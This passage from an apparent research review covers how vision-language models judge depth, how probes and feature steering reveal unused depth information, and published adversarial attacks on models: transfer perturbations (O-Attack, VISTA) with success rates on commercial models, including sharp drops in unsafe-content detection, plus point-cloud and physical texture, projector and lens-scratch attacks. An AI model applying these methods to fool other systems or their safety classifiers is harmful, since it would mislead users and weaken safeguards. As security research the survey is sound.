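Photographs mix many cues, so a gap might come from something other than height. To rule this out, Min and colleagues rendered SpatialTunnel, a corridor with identical walls, floor and ceiling. They fixed two objects at different depths and moved each through 16 positions around the corridor's cross-section, so an object near the ceiling could be as close as one on the floor. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to the right answer, "yes" or "no". Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.78 when the farther object appeared higher and 0.36 when it appeared lower. NVILA's gap was small, 0.50 against 0.47, but only because its answers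 were near chance. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.95 and 0.88, so height affects at least one very large model much less.

### Apparent size as a second cue

Zou and Marttinen tested size and height separately on eleven models. For each condition, they rendered 500 scenes of two simple shapes in a room. In a size conflict, the nearer object looks smaller and both are at the same height in the image. In a height conflict, the nearer object is higher in the image and both look equally large. They also selected similar conflicts from real photographs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

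| Model | Rendered, cues agree | Rendered, size conflict | Rendered, height conflict | Photographs, cues agree | Photographs, size conflict | Photographs, height conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4 | 50.2 | 42.8 | 89.2 | 77.5 | 75.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6 | 42.0 | 7.4 | 86.2 | 53.1 | 46.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4 | 39.0 | 24.2 | 87.5 | 70.8 | 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.6 | 32.6 | 46.8 | 86.9 | 64.1 | 52.8 |

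LLaVA-OneVision picked the farther object as the closer one in 93% of the rendered height conflicts, which is much worse than guessing and shows that its errors were systematic. Height misled eight of the eleven models more than size did. The more Zou and Marttinen enlarged the farther object, the more often a model called it the closer one. Photographs misled the models less, probably because natural conflicts are less extreme than rendered ones.

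### Frontier models and the flat picture

The models above are open and mostly small. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested three commercial models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort. The benchmark pairs rendered scenes of four to eight shapes on a plane with true-or-false statements about five relations: whether one object is closer than another, is taller than another, touches another, is between two others, or would fit through a gap.

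For each relation, Dan identified the shortcut someone might use to judge it from the flat image, and balanced the statements so that the shortcut gave the correct answer exactly half the time. In one scene, a cube covers 132 pixels and the gap between two other objects covers 60. The cube looks too wide for the gap because it is nearer to the camera, but on the ground it is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85 units wide. All three models answered that the cube would not fit, but changed their answer when Dan gave them a map of the scene from above.

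Dan also asked the models to draw such maps themselves from the picture. Let m be the depth-to-width ratio of a drawn map and c that of a layout copied straight from the picture, both measured against the true scene. The constancy index is

ln(m / c) / ln(1 / c)

The score is 0 for a flat copy of the picture and 1 for the true layout. On scenes of medium difficulty, the copy keeps 0.61 of the true ratio. Opus 5.5's maps keep 0.83, for a score of about 0.62, close to the median of 0.60 over individual scenes. The table shows results for medium-difficulty scenes. Each gap is the accuracy when the shortcut is right minus the accuracy when it is wrong, in percentage points.

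| Model | Accuracy, % | Gap, all relations | Gap without "touching" and "between" | Gap on "fits" | Constancy index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | 21 | 12 | 32 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5 | 35 | 27 | 65 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7 | 25 | 21 | 45 | 0.07 |

The column without "touching" and "between" is safer to rely on, because those items may simply be harder. In every misleading "touching" item where the objects do touch, a third object hides the contact, and the misleading false "between" items are all borderline cases. GPT-5.5's maps are as flat as the picture itself, while Opus 5.5 undoes more than half of the flattening. Dan estimates from older experiments that people looking at real scenes have an index of about 0.5. However, the maps do not explain individual mistakes, since errors in a model's map were only weakly related to errors in its answers on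 the misleading "fits" items.

The models could apply the relations when given the layout. With ground-plane coordinates and an exact definition of each relation, they got 99 to 100% right, and the gap disappeared. High reasoning effort also helped, reducing Opus 5.5's gap on "fits" from 32 to 10 points and raising GPT-5.5's accuracy on the misleading "fits" items from 33% to 57%.

The three models had almost no gap when asked which object was closer, but the shortcut in that test was apparent size. Height in the image gave the right answer for every item, so the main test could not reveal reliance on height. Dan therefore placed objects on pedestals in a small extra set, and the models got 16, 16 and 15 of the 16 misleading items right. They were 95 to 98% accurate on CV-Bench's photographs. The lower object was farther away in 88 of the 600 photographs, and those 88 account for 60 to 82%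 of each model's errors.

Photographs misled the models more when the question was which of two objects is closer to a third. On the 119 images where the wrong object looked closer, GPT-5.5 was right about half the time. An attacker would therefore have more errors to exploit in questions that compare sizes and gaps across depth than in questions about simple depth order. Good accuracy on clean photographs doesn't show that a model resists perturbations, though, since the classifiers in the first attacks were also accurate on clean images.

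### Whether the depth information is absent

A vision-language model can misjudge depth because depth information never reaches its language model, because the information arrives but has no effect on the answer, or because it influences the answer but a competing cue outweighs it. Measuring accuracy alone does not show which of these happened.

The results of Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos look most like a missing ability to judge depth. They built images with only one or two of the nine depth cues, in which one object was at a different depth from four others, and circled that object in red so the models could not confuse it with the others. Twelve models scored between 47% and 56%, no better than chance. Depth Anything V2 did better on the same images, so the images contain enough depth information. The twelve models included GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which are small and no longer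 new.

Researchers look for depth information inside a model by training a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts a quantity from the model's internal features. Zou and Marttinen averaged the features over each object's outline, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear probe on the difference to identify the closer object. On the rendered height conflicts, the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B was right in 99.0% of scenes, while the model's own answers were right in 42.8%. On photographs, the probe was right 83% to 92% of the time, depending on the layer. In *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), probes recover the slant of a textured surface from the image tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, although the model fails when asked about slant.

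These results make it unlikely that the newer open models lack depth information, but a probe, unlike the model, is trained on correct answers and told which pixels belong to each object. The rendered rooms also contained fog, which changes how distant objects look and may be easy to detect from local colour. Dan found that a simple regression recovered depth somewhat better from Qwen3-VL-4B's features than from exact pixel measurements (R², the share of variance explained, was 0.93 against 0.87). A more flexible method applied to those measurements reached 0.95. The features may therefore hold only the depth information that follows from the objects' positions and sizes in the picture, given a few assumptions about the floor.

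### Information that goes unused

Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, replaced the photograph with a grey rectangle and repeated the questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered above-or-below questions correctly 59% of the time with the photograph and 60% without it. A probe had read the right answer from the model's features 94% of the time. The model was mostly answering "above" by default, and the probe had learned that bias. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that a model sees something unless the result disappears when the image is removed. Zou and Marttinen ran this check on their probe, and its accuracy on photographs with height conflicts fell from 83% to 40%.

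*Consistent Yet Wrong* (Bhat and Yamasaki, 2026) tests whether distance estimates show the same insensitivity. It asks models for the distance in metres between two marked regions, using 176 pairs of regions, each seen from two to ten viewpoints. The true distance is the same from every viewpoint, so a good model should give the same answer each time. Because a model can also repeat a wrong answer, the paper also measures the error and how often a model gives its most common answer across the whole test.

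| Model | Average error (m) | Share of answers equal to the most common one | Effective number of different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZoeDepth (a depth network) | 4.6 | 1% | 450 |
| InternVL3-8B | 6.2 | 19% | 12 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.4 | 40% | 7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 56% | 3 |

A model that gives only about three different answers can hardly be measuring depth. Some of the clustering may just be rounding, because language models tend to give round figures while depth networks output decimals. Rounding cannot explain errors of 6 to 8 m, but most of the error came from outdoor driving scenes, where the depth network ZoeDepth was also inaccurate, with an error of 8.1 m.

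They also compared the internal features for 512 pairs of different viewpoints that produced identical answers. In Qwen2-VL the features differed, which they interpreted as a failure at the decision stage. In SpatialRGPT, a model built for spatial questions, the features hardly changed. The Qwen2-VL result is ambiguous because a model that measured correctly would also produce the same number from different views. The evidence for indifference comes from the errors and the repeated answers.

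Li and Yu (2026), in *From Hallucination to Grounding*, had models answer questions about scenes and also write out each scene as a list of sizes, distances and directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on the descriptions (64.9 and 64.6), but Flash scored 47.7 on the questions and Pro 58.9. Li and Yu conclude that Flash builds a reasonable layout but fails to use it. The gap may also come from reasoning, which they switched off for Flash but could only limit for Pro.

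Depth information may also become harder to use as it passes through the network. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* (2026) traces depth through the language model of Qwen3-VL. The error of a linear probe rises from 0.074 at the first layer to 0.907 at the last, while a small nonlinear network still reads depth at the last layer with an error of 0.074. Feeding clean depth features back in at the first layer raised the accuracy of indoor depth ordering by 13.1 points.

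### Information that a cue overrules

When a model relies on another cue instead of depth, its answer depends on the image but is still wrong. Liao and colleagues found this pattern for questions about whether one object is in front of or behind another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered correctly 31% of the time with the photograph and 45% without it. The capable models among the fourteen they studied also did worse with the image. But those models did well on questions about metric depth, so the effect seems to depend on the type of question too.

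Min and colleagues looked for the cause in the features. They asked each question twice with the objects in swapped order, subtracted the two internal states, and averaged the differences for each relation. This gives one direction for "above", one for "far", and so on. Their index of how much height and distance overlap is

¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

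The overlap index is 0 if height and distance are independent, and 1 if "above" and "far" are the same direction and "below" and "close" are both the opposite direction. All the tabulated models scored between 0.28 and 0.61. The index alone doesn't predict a model's answers. Molmo's index rose from 0.28 to 0.47 after training on 2 million examples, but its accuracy on conflicting questions rose on EmbSpatial and fell slightly on CV-Bench.

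Part of the height signal comes from the position code, which tells the vision encoder where each patch lies. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) mirrored only this code in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, top to bottom, without changing any pixels. On CV-Bench, this weakened the model's tendency to treat higher objects as farther. Randomly shuffling the rows of the code had a similar effect, and the result did not repeat on EmbSpatial-Bench. If the position code does matter, it limits an attacker who can change only pixels, because pixels don't affect the code.

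*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that adding an internal direction for "higher in the image" in LLaVA-1.5 also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely. Height evidently influences the model's depth answers, but in the opposite way to the perspective rule that objects higher in an image tend to be farther away.

Zou and Marttinen's second experiment is the best evidence that depth information can win if it is strong enough. Their probe gives a direction v in the features along which nearer and farther objects differ. With c_A and c_B as the average features of the two objects, they computed

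z = v · (c_A − c_B)

A positive z means the features place A nearer. In that case, the researchers pushed A's features along v and B's the opposite way, and they did the reverse when z was negative. They did not use the true depth. In rendered scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 50% to 91% in size conflicts and from 43% to 71% in height conflicts. Pushing along random directions had almost no effect, and reversing the push reversed the change in the answers. Instructing the model to ignore the cues slightly lowered its accuracy.

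The edit worked less well in other models. For Gemma-4-12B, accuracy rose by 9 and 4 points on the rendered conflicts but fell by 8 and 1 points on photographs. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy rose by 1 and 6 points on photographs and fell by 2 points on CV-Bench. So in some models the depth signal is easy to read but not easy to use.

The vector that Zou and Marttinen added to each of an object's tokens was also large. In the rendered scenes, it was as long as an average token. Reversing it made answers worse, but they added it directly inside the network. An attacker would have to produce a similar shift by changing pixels within a small budget, and Zou and Marttinen did not test whether that is possible.

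## Perturbing vision-language models, open and closed

An attacker who has a vision-language model's weights can use PGD to change its answer from one word to another, as in NVIDIA's traffic-light example. The weights of commercial models are closed, so an attacker usually relies on transfer. Targeted perturbations transferred badly between depth networks in 2020, but by 2026 they transferred well to commercial vision-language models, at least when the attacker wanted the model to describe a different scene. There is much less evidence on whether they can change an answer about distance.

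### How a perturbation reaches a model the attacker cannot inspect

The usual surrogates are CLIP encoders, which OpenAI introduced in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on captioned images, and each outputs a vector. Training pulls the vectors of a matching image and caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart, so two photographs of sheep get similar vectors even if their pixels have little in common.

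Suppose an attacker wants a model to describe a photograph of a motorboat as sheep. The attacker picks a photograph of sheep as the target, x_t. If f is the image encoder, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximizes

cos( f(x + δ), f(x_t) )

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

The perturbation can work on a closed model because that model also has to turn a photograph of sheep into text about sheep, and its developers probably trained it on similar captioned images from the web. Encoders with similar training may rely on similar patterns in the pixels. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because companies publish little about their encoders or data.

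Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, checked part of it on open models before building their own attack, O-Attack. They gave 1,000 captioned images to two CLIP encoders and two open vision-language models, and compared how the networks arranged the images internally. Their measure was centered kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of X and Y are the same images and the columns are two networks' features, each shifted to average zero, then

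CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when both networks arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale. The largest CLIP encoder resembled InternVL-3.5, an open vision-language model, more closely in some layers shortly before the end than in the final layers. Most earlier attacks had matched only the final layer. Nie and colleagues caution that a high CKA doesn't guarantee transfer.

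A perturbation can also score well on its surrogate by exploiting a quirk that no other encoder shares. Random crops make this harder. At each step, the attacker crops and enlarges a random piece of the perturbed image and measures the similarity on it, so a pattern that works only at one position or scale gains little. In O-Attack, raising the number of crops per step from three to ten increased the average success rate on six commercial models from 71.7% to 81.4%.

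Using several encoders also helps, but averaging their scores can hide a failure. Suppose pattern A reaches similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on three encoders, and pattern B reaches 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. A has the higher mean (0.60 against 0.57), but O-Attack subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiple of 1, A scores 0.47 and B 0.56. B is more likely to work on an unseen fourth model, since A already failed on one of the three encoders used to compute it. With three CLIP encoders, O-Attack succeeded 81.4% of the time on the six models, and with a single encoder it reached at least 60%. A fourth encoder added less than one percentage point.

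### What O-Attack achieved

Nie and colleagues compared O-Attack with six earlier methods, including M-Attack and FOA-Attack, both from 2025. M-Attack matches random crops of the perturbed image to the target image. FOA-Attack also matches individual patches of the two images, pairing them to minimize the total mismatch. Both use the same three CLIP encoders as O-Attack, but they use only the final layer and ignore text. O-Attack matches several late layers and pulls the image towards captions of the target and away from captions of the original. It also randomly switches off parts of the encoders so that the perturbation can't depend on any one part.

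The source images were 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, and the targets were 1,000 photographs from COCO. The perturbation budget was 16/255, about three times the largest in Wong and colleagues' depth attacks. Each image took about four minutes to compute on a consumer graphics card, with no queries to the models under attack. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, on the ten models the paper calls frontier commercial models.

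| Model version | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.1 | 35.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.8 | 50.2 | 81.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 38.2 | 48.3 | 80.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6 | 50.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.9 | 41.4 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 52.2 | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9 | 37.6 | 64.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 52.2 | 58.1 | 84.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 31.1 | 40.6 | 62.3 |
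| Step 3.7 Flash | 17.0 | 26.5 | 70.6 |
| Average | 36.2 | 44.0 | 77.1 |

The comparison with these two baselines overstates the progress. M-Attack-V2, a 2026 successor that uses four encoders, averaged 65.5% on the same models, so O-Attack's lead over the best earlier method was 11.6 points. Calling the models "frontier" is also generous, because Flash-Lite is a light version of Gemini, and the paper's version list gives Grok 4.1 Fast where its results give Grok 4.3. Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.6V have public weights, although Nie and colleagues used them only through an interface, as they would a closed model. On 14 further models, O-Attack averaged 81.7%, with a low of 49.2% on the light version of ByteDance's Seed 2.0.

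Developers have since released newer versions of at least four of the ten models. OpenAI announced its current flagship in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). News articles also report newer versions of Sonnet (*Anthropic announces 'Claude Sonnet 5.5'*, ASCII.jp, September 2026), MiMo (*Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, TechNode, September 2026) and Grok (*SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*, 9to5Mac, August 2026). Nie and colleagues tested two models newer than those in the table, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in smaller experiments. O-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 in 64% of cases without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort, so longer reasoning did not protect the model.

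An attack's success against one model version is weak evidence that it will work against the next. The title of the M-Attack paper claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, but Nie and colleagues measured 29.1% for the same method on GPT-5.4. Differences between the tests may explain part of the drop.

O-Attack also needs a large perturbation budget. On six of the models, its average success rate fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. The rates for M-Attack and FOA-Attack fell to 12.2% and 14.7% at 8/255.

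Nie and colleagues give weak evidence that the perturbations are imperceptible. At 16/255, the typical change was about 11 levels out of 255, and at 8/255 it was about 6. The 28 viewers in Wong and colleagues' test saw changes of only five levels or less. Some of the models also described the images as altered. Seed 2.0 called one a "distorted, glitched image", and Gemini described another as a surreal composite.

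### What counts as success

For each attack, the model under test captioned the perturbed image and the target image. A language model then rated the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and Nie and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success. Under the rating instructions, the judge should ignore fine-grained details and give 0.5 to 0.7 to captions with the same subject but "different perspectives or missing details". An attack can therefore count as a success even if the caption names the right animal in the wrong place.

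Nie and colleagues also asked the models questions about 300 of the original photographs. O-Attack reduced average accuracy across six models from 60.7% to 16.1%. This test is stricter because the answers have to get particular details right. But the perturbation had already replaced much of the scene that the models described, so they would get most questions wrong whatever the topic. Nie and colleagues do not report accuracy on spatial questions separately.

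In a third test, the models had to decide whether an image contained a given kind of unsafe content. O-Attack reduced GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. This test also depends on what the image shows rather than where objects are.

### An attack guided by the model's own answers

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), posted in October, presents VISTA, a method that tests which parts of an image a model relies on. VISTA covers one region at a time with a grey square and records how much the model's description changes. It then concentrates the perturbation on the regions that matter most. The pixel changes still come from open encoders, of which VISTA uses eight.

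VISTA has two versions. One sends 121 queries per image to the model under attack, and the other sends them to Qwen3-VL, an open model, instead. Both used a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 100 pairs of images. The first version succeeded on GPT-5 in 97% of cases, on Gemini 3.5 Flash in 85% and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. The second reached 93%, 81% and 64%, so the parts of an image that matter to one model seem to matter to others too.

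For these rates, VISTA counts a similarity of 0.3 or more as success, a looser threshold than O-Attack's. VISTA also reports results for the query version at stricter thresholds.

| Lowest similarity that counts | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

At a threshold of 0.5, VISTA's 31% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 is far below O-Attack's 81.6% on the same model, even though VISTA had queried it. The two papers also disagree about the baselines on this model. Nie and colleagues report 42.8% for M-Attack and 50.2% for FOA-Attack, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9% and 20%. The VISTA paper's looser threshold should have made its numbers higher. Chance can't explain the gap for M-Attack, since the 95% interval for the 9% figure runs from about 5% to 16%.

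The cause may be the experimental set-up. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy shrank the images to 224 × 224 pixels, and they may have run the baselines with different surrogates or settings. Without a shared protocol, success rates from the two papers can't be compared, and neither rate is a stable property of the model.

The results disagree in the same way at smaller budgets. At 8/255, VISTA succeeded in 82% of cases on GPT-5 but only 5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Nie and colleagues report 40% for O-Attack on the same Claude model. Earlier methods did no better than VISTA on Claude at that budget.

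The automatic judge does not seem to be the problem. Three people rated 300 of the VISTA answers without seeing the judge's scores, and agreed with it in 93.7% of cases. They counted 77.7% of the answers as successes, compared with the judge's 79.3%. However, they were answering the same broad question as the judge, whether the answer matched the target's content.

### Whether these attacks change answers about space

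The published attacks mainly change which objects a model reports. In VISTA's tests, each target had three keywords, and at least one appeared in 91% of GPT-5's descriptions, at least two in 39%, and all three in 22%. The descriptions usually included the target's main subject but left out most of the details.

The examples in the O-Attack paper follow the same pattern. When the target was sheep in a grassy field and the original was a motorboat, nearly all the models mentioned sheep but placed them in a red truck, a livestock trailer, a bus or the cabin of a speedboat. When the target was a man in bed with cats, the models disagreed about the number of cats. One relation did transfer reliably, since every model described people riding an elephant when the target showed that. But this is weak evidence that layout transfers, because a model that recognizes people and an elephant in one picture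 would probably guess "riding" anyway.

The surrogates' training may explain this. Captions usually name objects and actions and rarely give distances, so CLIP's vectors probably encode much more about what is in a picture than about how far away it is. If an attacker wants a mug to seem four metres away instead of two, the natural target is a photograph of the same room with the mug moved back. But that photograph would have the same caption and nearly the same vector as the original, so matching it would require little change to the image's vector.

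However, vision-language models do contain depth information, and *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* found that it is easiest to read in the early layers. O-Attack matches late layers, where images and captions correspond most closely. An attack on depth might have to match other layers, and it is unclear whether such a perturbation would transfer.

The nearest study of geometry in closed models uses visible distortions. Burger, Trotter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic-to-Geometric Gap in Adversarial Defenses Against Vision-Language Model-Based Plagiarism*, wanted to stop students from photographing an exam question and submitting a model's answer. They warped the images, added grey specks and lines, and imitated repeated photocopying, while keeping the problems legible. Their automated tests used 80 diagrams of logic gates and 30 Karnaugh maps, which are grids where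 a cell's position determines its meaning. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and report that the distortions made every model less accurate to some degree.

In a smaller manual test, some distortions turned wrong answers into right ones, possibly by chance. The study suggests that positions in a picture are a weak point, but it used no computed perturbations, and tracing a circuit is a different task from judging depth.

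As of October 2026, no published study appears to use an imperceptible perturbation to change a vision-language model's answers about distance, depth order or layout while the objects stay the same. One may exist, since the field is large and moves quickly. The idea that models prone to following misleading cues are also easier to attack on depth is still an inference.

The inference is reasonable under the linear account of perturbations. Suppose, in an invented example, that a model scores the right answer 1.0 higher than the wrong one when the cues agree with the true depth, but only 0.2 higher when one cue conflicts with it. If the absolute gradients of this difference add up to 50 over all the pixel values, a budget of ε can shift it by up to 50ε. Reversing the first answer then takes a budget of 0.02, or about five levels, and reversing the second takes 0.004, or about one level. If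 a cue already produces the wrong answer, no perturbation is needed. The example assumes the same gradients in both scenes, though they could differ.

A model can also be hard to attack merely because its answer hardly depends on the image, so the gradients are small and changing the image has little effect. In Liao and colleagues' blank-image test, as Cui and colleagues summarize it, left-right answers depended on the image in every capable model, while above-below answers mostly did not. Left-right answers are therefore probably easier to change than above-below answers.

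A researcher with the weights of an open model such as Qwen3-VL could run PGD directly on the difference between the scores for "the mug is closer" and "the chair is closer". Comparing the smallest successful budgets for scenes where the cues agree and scenes where they conflict would show whether cue-following makes an attack easier. The experiment would also show whether depth answers change before the model starts describing different objects. The researcher could then test whether the attack transfers to commercial models, scoring the depth answer instead of the caption.

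### Models that read point clouds

A point cloud is a list of 3D positions on an object's surface. Some vision-language models take one as input instead of a picture, so they don't have to infer depth from pictorial cues. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of 3D Large Vision-Language Models* (January 2026), Liu and Cheung tested whether this makes the models harder to attack. They attacked two open models, PointLLM and GPT4Point, with full access to the weights.

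Liu and Cheung used two kinds of attack. The feature attack moves the vectors that the encoder passes to the language model away from those of the original cloud (untargeted) or towards those of another object (targeted). The caption attack makes the correct caption less likely or a chosen one more likely.

A pixel budget has no direct equivalent for point clouds, because moving a few points can leave a visible dent. The attacks therefore penalise shape distortion with a term that includes the Chamfer distance between the original and altered clouds and spreads each movement smoothly over neighbouring points.

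GPT-4 rated each caption from 0 to 100 by how many of an object's attributes it got right. For the untargeted scores in the table, GPT-4 compared captions with the correct description, so a low score means the attack succeeded. For the targeted scores, it compared them with the attacker's chosen description, so a high score means the attack succeeded. Brackets show the Chamfer distance in hundredths.

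| Model | Attack | Untargeted score | Targeted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM-7B | none | 46.6 | 4.0 |
| PointLLM-7B | feature | 26.4 (1.87) | 7.1 (4.62) |
| PointLLM-7B | caption | 31.8 (6.60) | 9.6 (15.26) |
| GPT4Point-2.7B | none | 48.4 | 4.2 |
| GPT4Point-2.7B | feature | 9.9 (1.51) | 17.5 (2.92) |
| GPT4Point-2.7B | caption | 11.2 (2.26) | 27.7 (5.75) |

The untargeted attacks cut GPT4Point's score by up to 80%. The best targeted attack scored 27.7, little more than half the model's score for correctly describing an unaltered object. That attack also distorted the shape more than twice as much as the untargeted caption attack. On PointLLM, the targeted attacks barely worked, even with much larger distortions.

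Liu and Cheung conclude that image models are easier to steer towards a chosen answer than point-cloud models. They attribute this to irregular internal features in the point-cloud models, which were trained on much less data. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose because a limit on pixel values and a penalty on moved points measure different things. Targeted attacks are usually harder than untargeted ones for image models too.

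The tests also used single objects, not scenes, and scored object categories and captions. They show that an attacker can make a model misdescribe an object even when the input is 3D, but they don't measure whether the model would misjudge which of two objects is nearer. Measured point clouds do have one practical advantage for distance, because the positions are in the data. An ordinary program can compute the distance to an object without the model, and an attacker would have to move the points by a metre to change that result by a metre.

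That advantage shrinks if the 3D input comes from a depth network instead of a sensor. *When Depth Is Better Told Than Shown* reports that adding an estimated depth map to the photograph made a model worse at comparing individual objects, because small mistakes in depth order reversed its answers. Questions about larger regions tolerated a lot of noise because random errors average out, but an attacker's errors would not be random. The 2020 attacks on depth networks pushed whole objects 5 or 10% farther away, and averaging over an object doesn't remove an error with the same sign at every pixel.

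## Attacks on real objects, cameras and robots

An attacker can add a perturbation to the images a car or robot receives only by breaking into the link between its camera and its model. Without that access, the attacker can only change what the camera sees, or the camera itself. Printed textures, projected light, scratched lenses and plain stripes have all shifted depth estimates in real photographs, but people can see almost all of these changes.

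### From a printed surface to the pixels

PGD fits a perturbation to one grid of pixels, and neighbouring pixels often need opposite changes. Suppose an attacker prints such a pattern on the back of a car as a checkerboard of slightly lighter and slightly darker squares. With a focal length of 700 pixels, one pixel covers 2.9 cm of a car 20 m away, so a pattern made for that distance has squares 2.9 cm wide. At 40 m, each pixel covers two lighter and two darker squares, and their changes cancel. At 20 m, a sideways shift of 1.4 cm also cancels them, because every pixel then covers half of a lighter square and half of a darker one.

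Even at the right distance and position, a difference of a few levels may not reach the model. The printer has to reproduce it, the lens blurs it, and the sensor adds random noise. Shade that halves the light from the car also roughly halves the difference, unless the camera raises its exposure. In Wong and colleagues' tests, blur alone raised the budget the attack needed tenfold.

The attacker also loses control of most of the picture. The back of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall, 20 m away, fills about 3,300 of the 122,880 pixels in a 640 × 192 image, or 2.7%. In the linear model from the first section, changing every value in the image by 0.01 moved the estimated depth by 3.7 m. The same change to the car's pixels alone would move it by 10 cm. Moving it by 3.7 m would require changing each of those values by 0.37, or about 95 levels out of 255, which anyone would notice. Real networks probably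 give the car's own pixels more weight than distant ones, so the change needed is likely to be smaller. Even so, an attacker who can change only the object usually has to make visible changes.

### Averaging over viewpoints and lighting

To make a texture work from more than one position, the attacker optimizes it against many views at once. Let p be the texture and rᵢ(p) the image of the scene with that texture, seen from distance, angle and lighting i. An untargeted attacker looks for the p that maximizes

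(1/N) Σᵢ L( f(rᵢ(p)), y )

Researchers call this expectation over transformation. Each step follows the gradient averaged over all N views. Suppose making one small spot of the texture brighter would raise the loss by 1 in the first view and lower it by 1 in the second. The average is 0, so the optimizer doesn't change the spot. If brightening a large area raises the loss by 0.4 in one view and 0.3 in the other, the average is 0.35 and the area gets brighter. Averaging therefore tends to remove fine detail and keep large shapes that people can easily see.

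In a 2022 physical attack on single-image depth estimation, a team stuck printed patches on a vehicle and caused average errors above 6 m in real driving video, according to *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026). Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation*, moved from patches to full vehicle textures with 3D2Fool, which they tested across types of vehicle, depth networks, weather and viewpoints. When they printed the textures and put them on model vehicles, the depth error exceeded 10 m. A person would see a vehicle covered in camouflage. Because these physical tests used model vehicles and measured a network's depth error, they don't show how a self-driving car would react.

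Two other attacks from 2024 work without covering the car. AdvRM puts the patch on the road, disguised as a road marking, and exploits how heavily depth networks rely on the road surface. This is similar to the billboard that Wong and colleagues imagined, although the marking is visible. Pi-Jack arranges objects in the scene to give the network misleading geometric cues, and shifted depth estimates by about 10 m in physical tests.

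### Light projected onto an object

An attacker can project a pattern onto an object without touching it, but a projector can only brighten a surface. The pattern's appearance is also hard to predict because it mixes with the room's light and the object's colour. Kusakabe and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the pattern in the real scene. They projected a pattern onto the object, photographed it, ran the depth network on the photograph, and scored how far the result was from a depth map of the scene without the object. A gradient-free search, a simpler relative of the one used against splatting models, then proposed new patterns.

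Their attack worked much better on a real locker when they tuned the pattern in the real scene instead of in a simulator. The pattern tuned in simulation made the right half of the locker vanish from the simulated depth map, but it caused much smaller errors when they projected it onto the real locker. The pattern tuned in the real scene caused errors there about as large as those the simulated pattern had caused in simulation.

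To measure how much of an object remained in the depth estimate, they divided the estimated distance between the object and the background by the original distance, and averaged this over the object's pixels. If a locker stands at 2 m in front of a wall at 3 m, an estimate of 2.7 m gives 0.3. The small version of Depth Anything V2 scored 0.312, so the attack moved the estimated depth, on average, more than two-thirds of the way to the background. This is rare evidence of an attack on a current depth model, but we can learn little from it about faint perturbations, since the team describes the projected light as substantial and perceptible.

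The search ran for 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns, or 54,400 photographs, and needed the network's depth map for each. At one photograph per second, that would take about 15 hours. All the tests used an indoor scene at one-twelfth scale, without a robot or vehicle. The team did not average over viewpoints or test a moving camera, so a pattern tuned for one position might fail from another.

### Scratches on the lens

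A scratch on a camera's lens or protective cover is too close to be in focus, so it normally doesn't show in the image. But when a small bright light such as a headlight shines through the scratch, the light scatters into a streak across the image. The streak appears near the light, so a car's headlights produce a streak on or beside that car. He et al. optimized the position and angle of two scratches so that the streak would make a vehicle seem closer or farther away.

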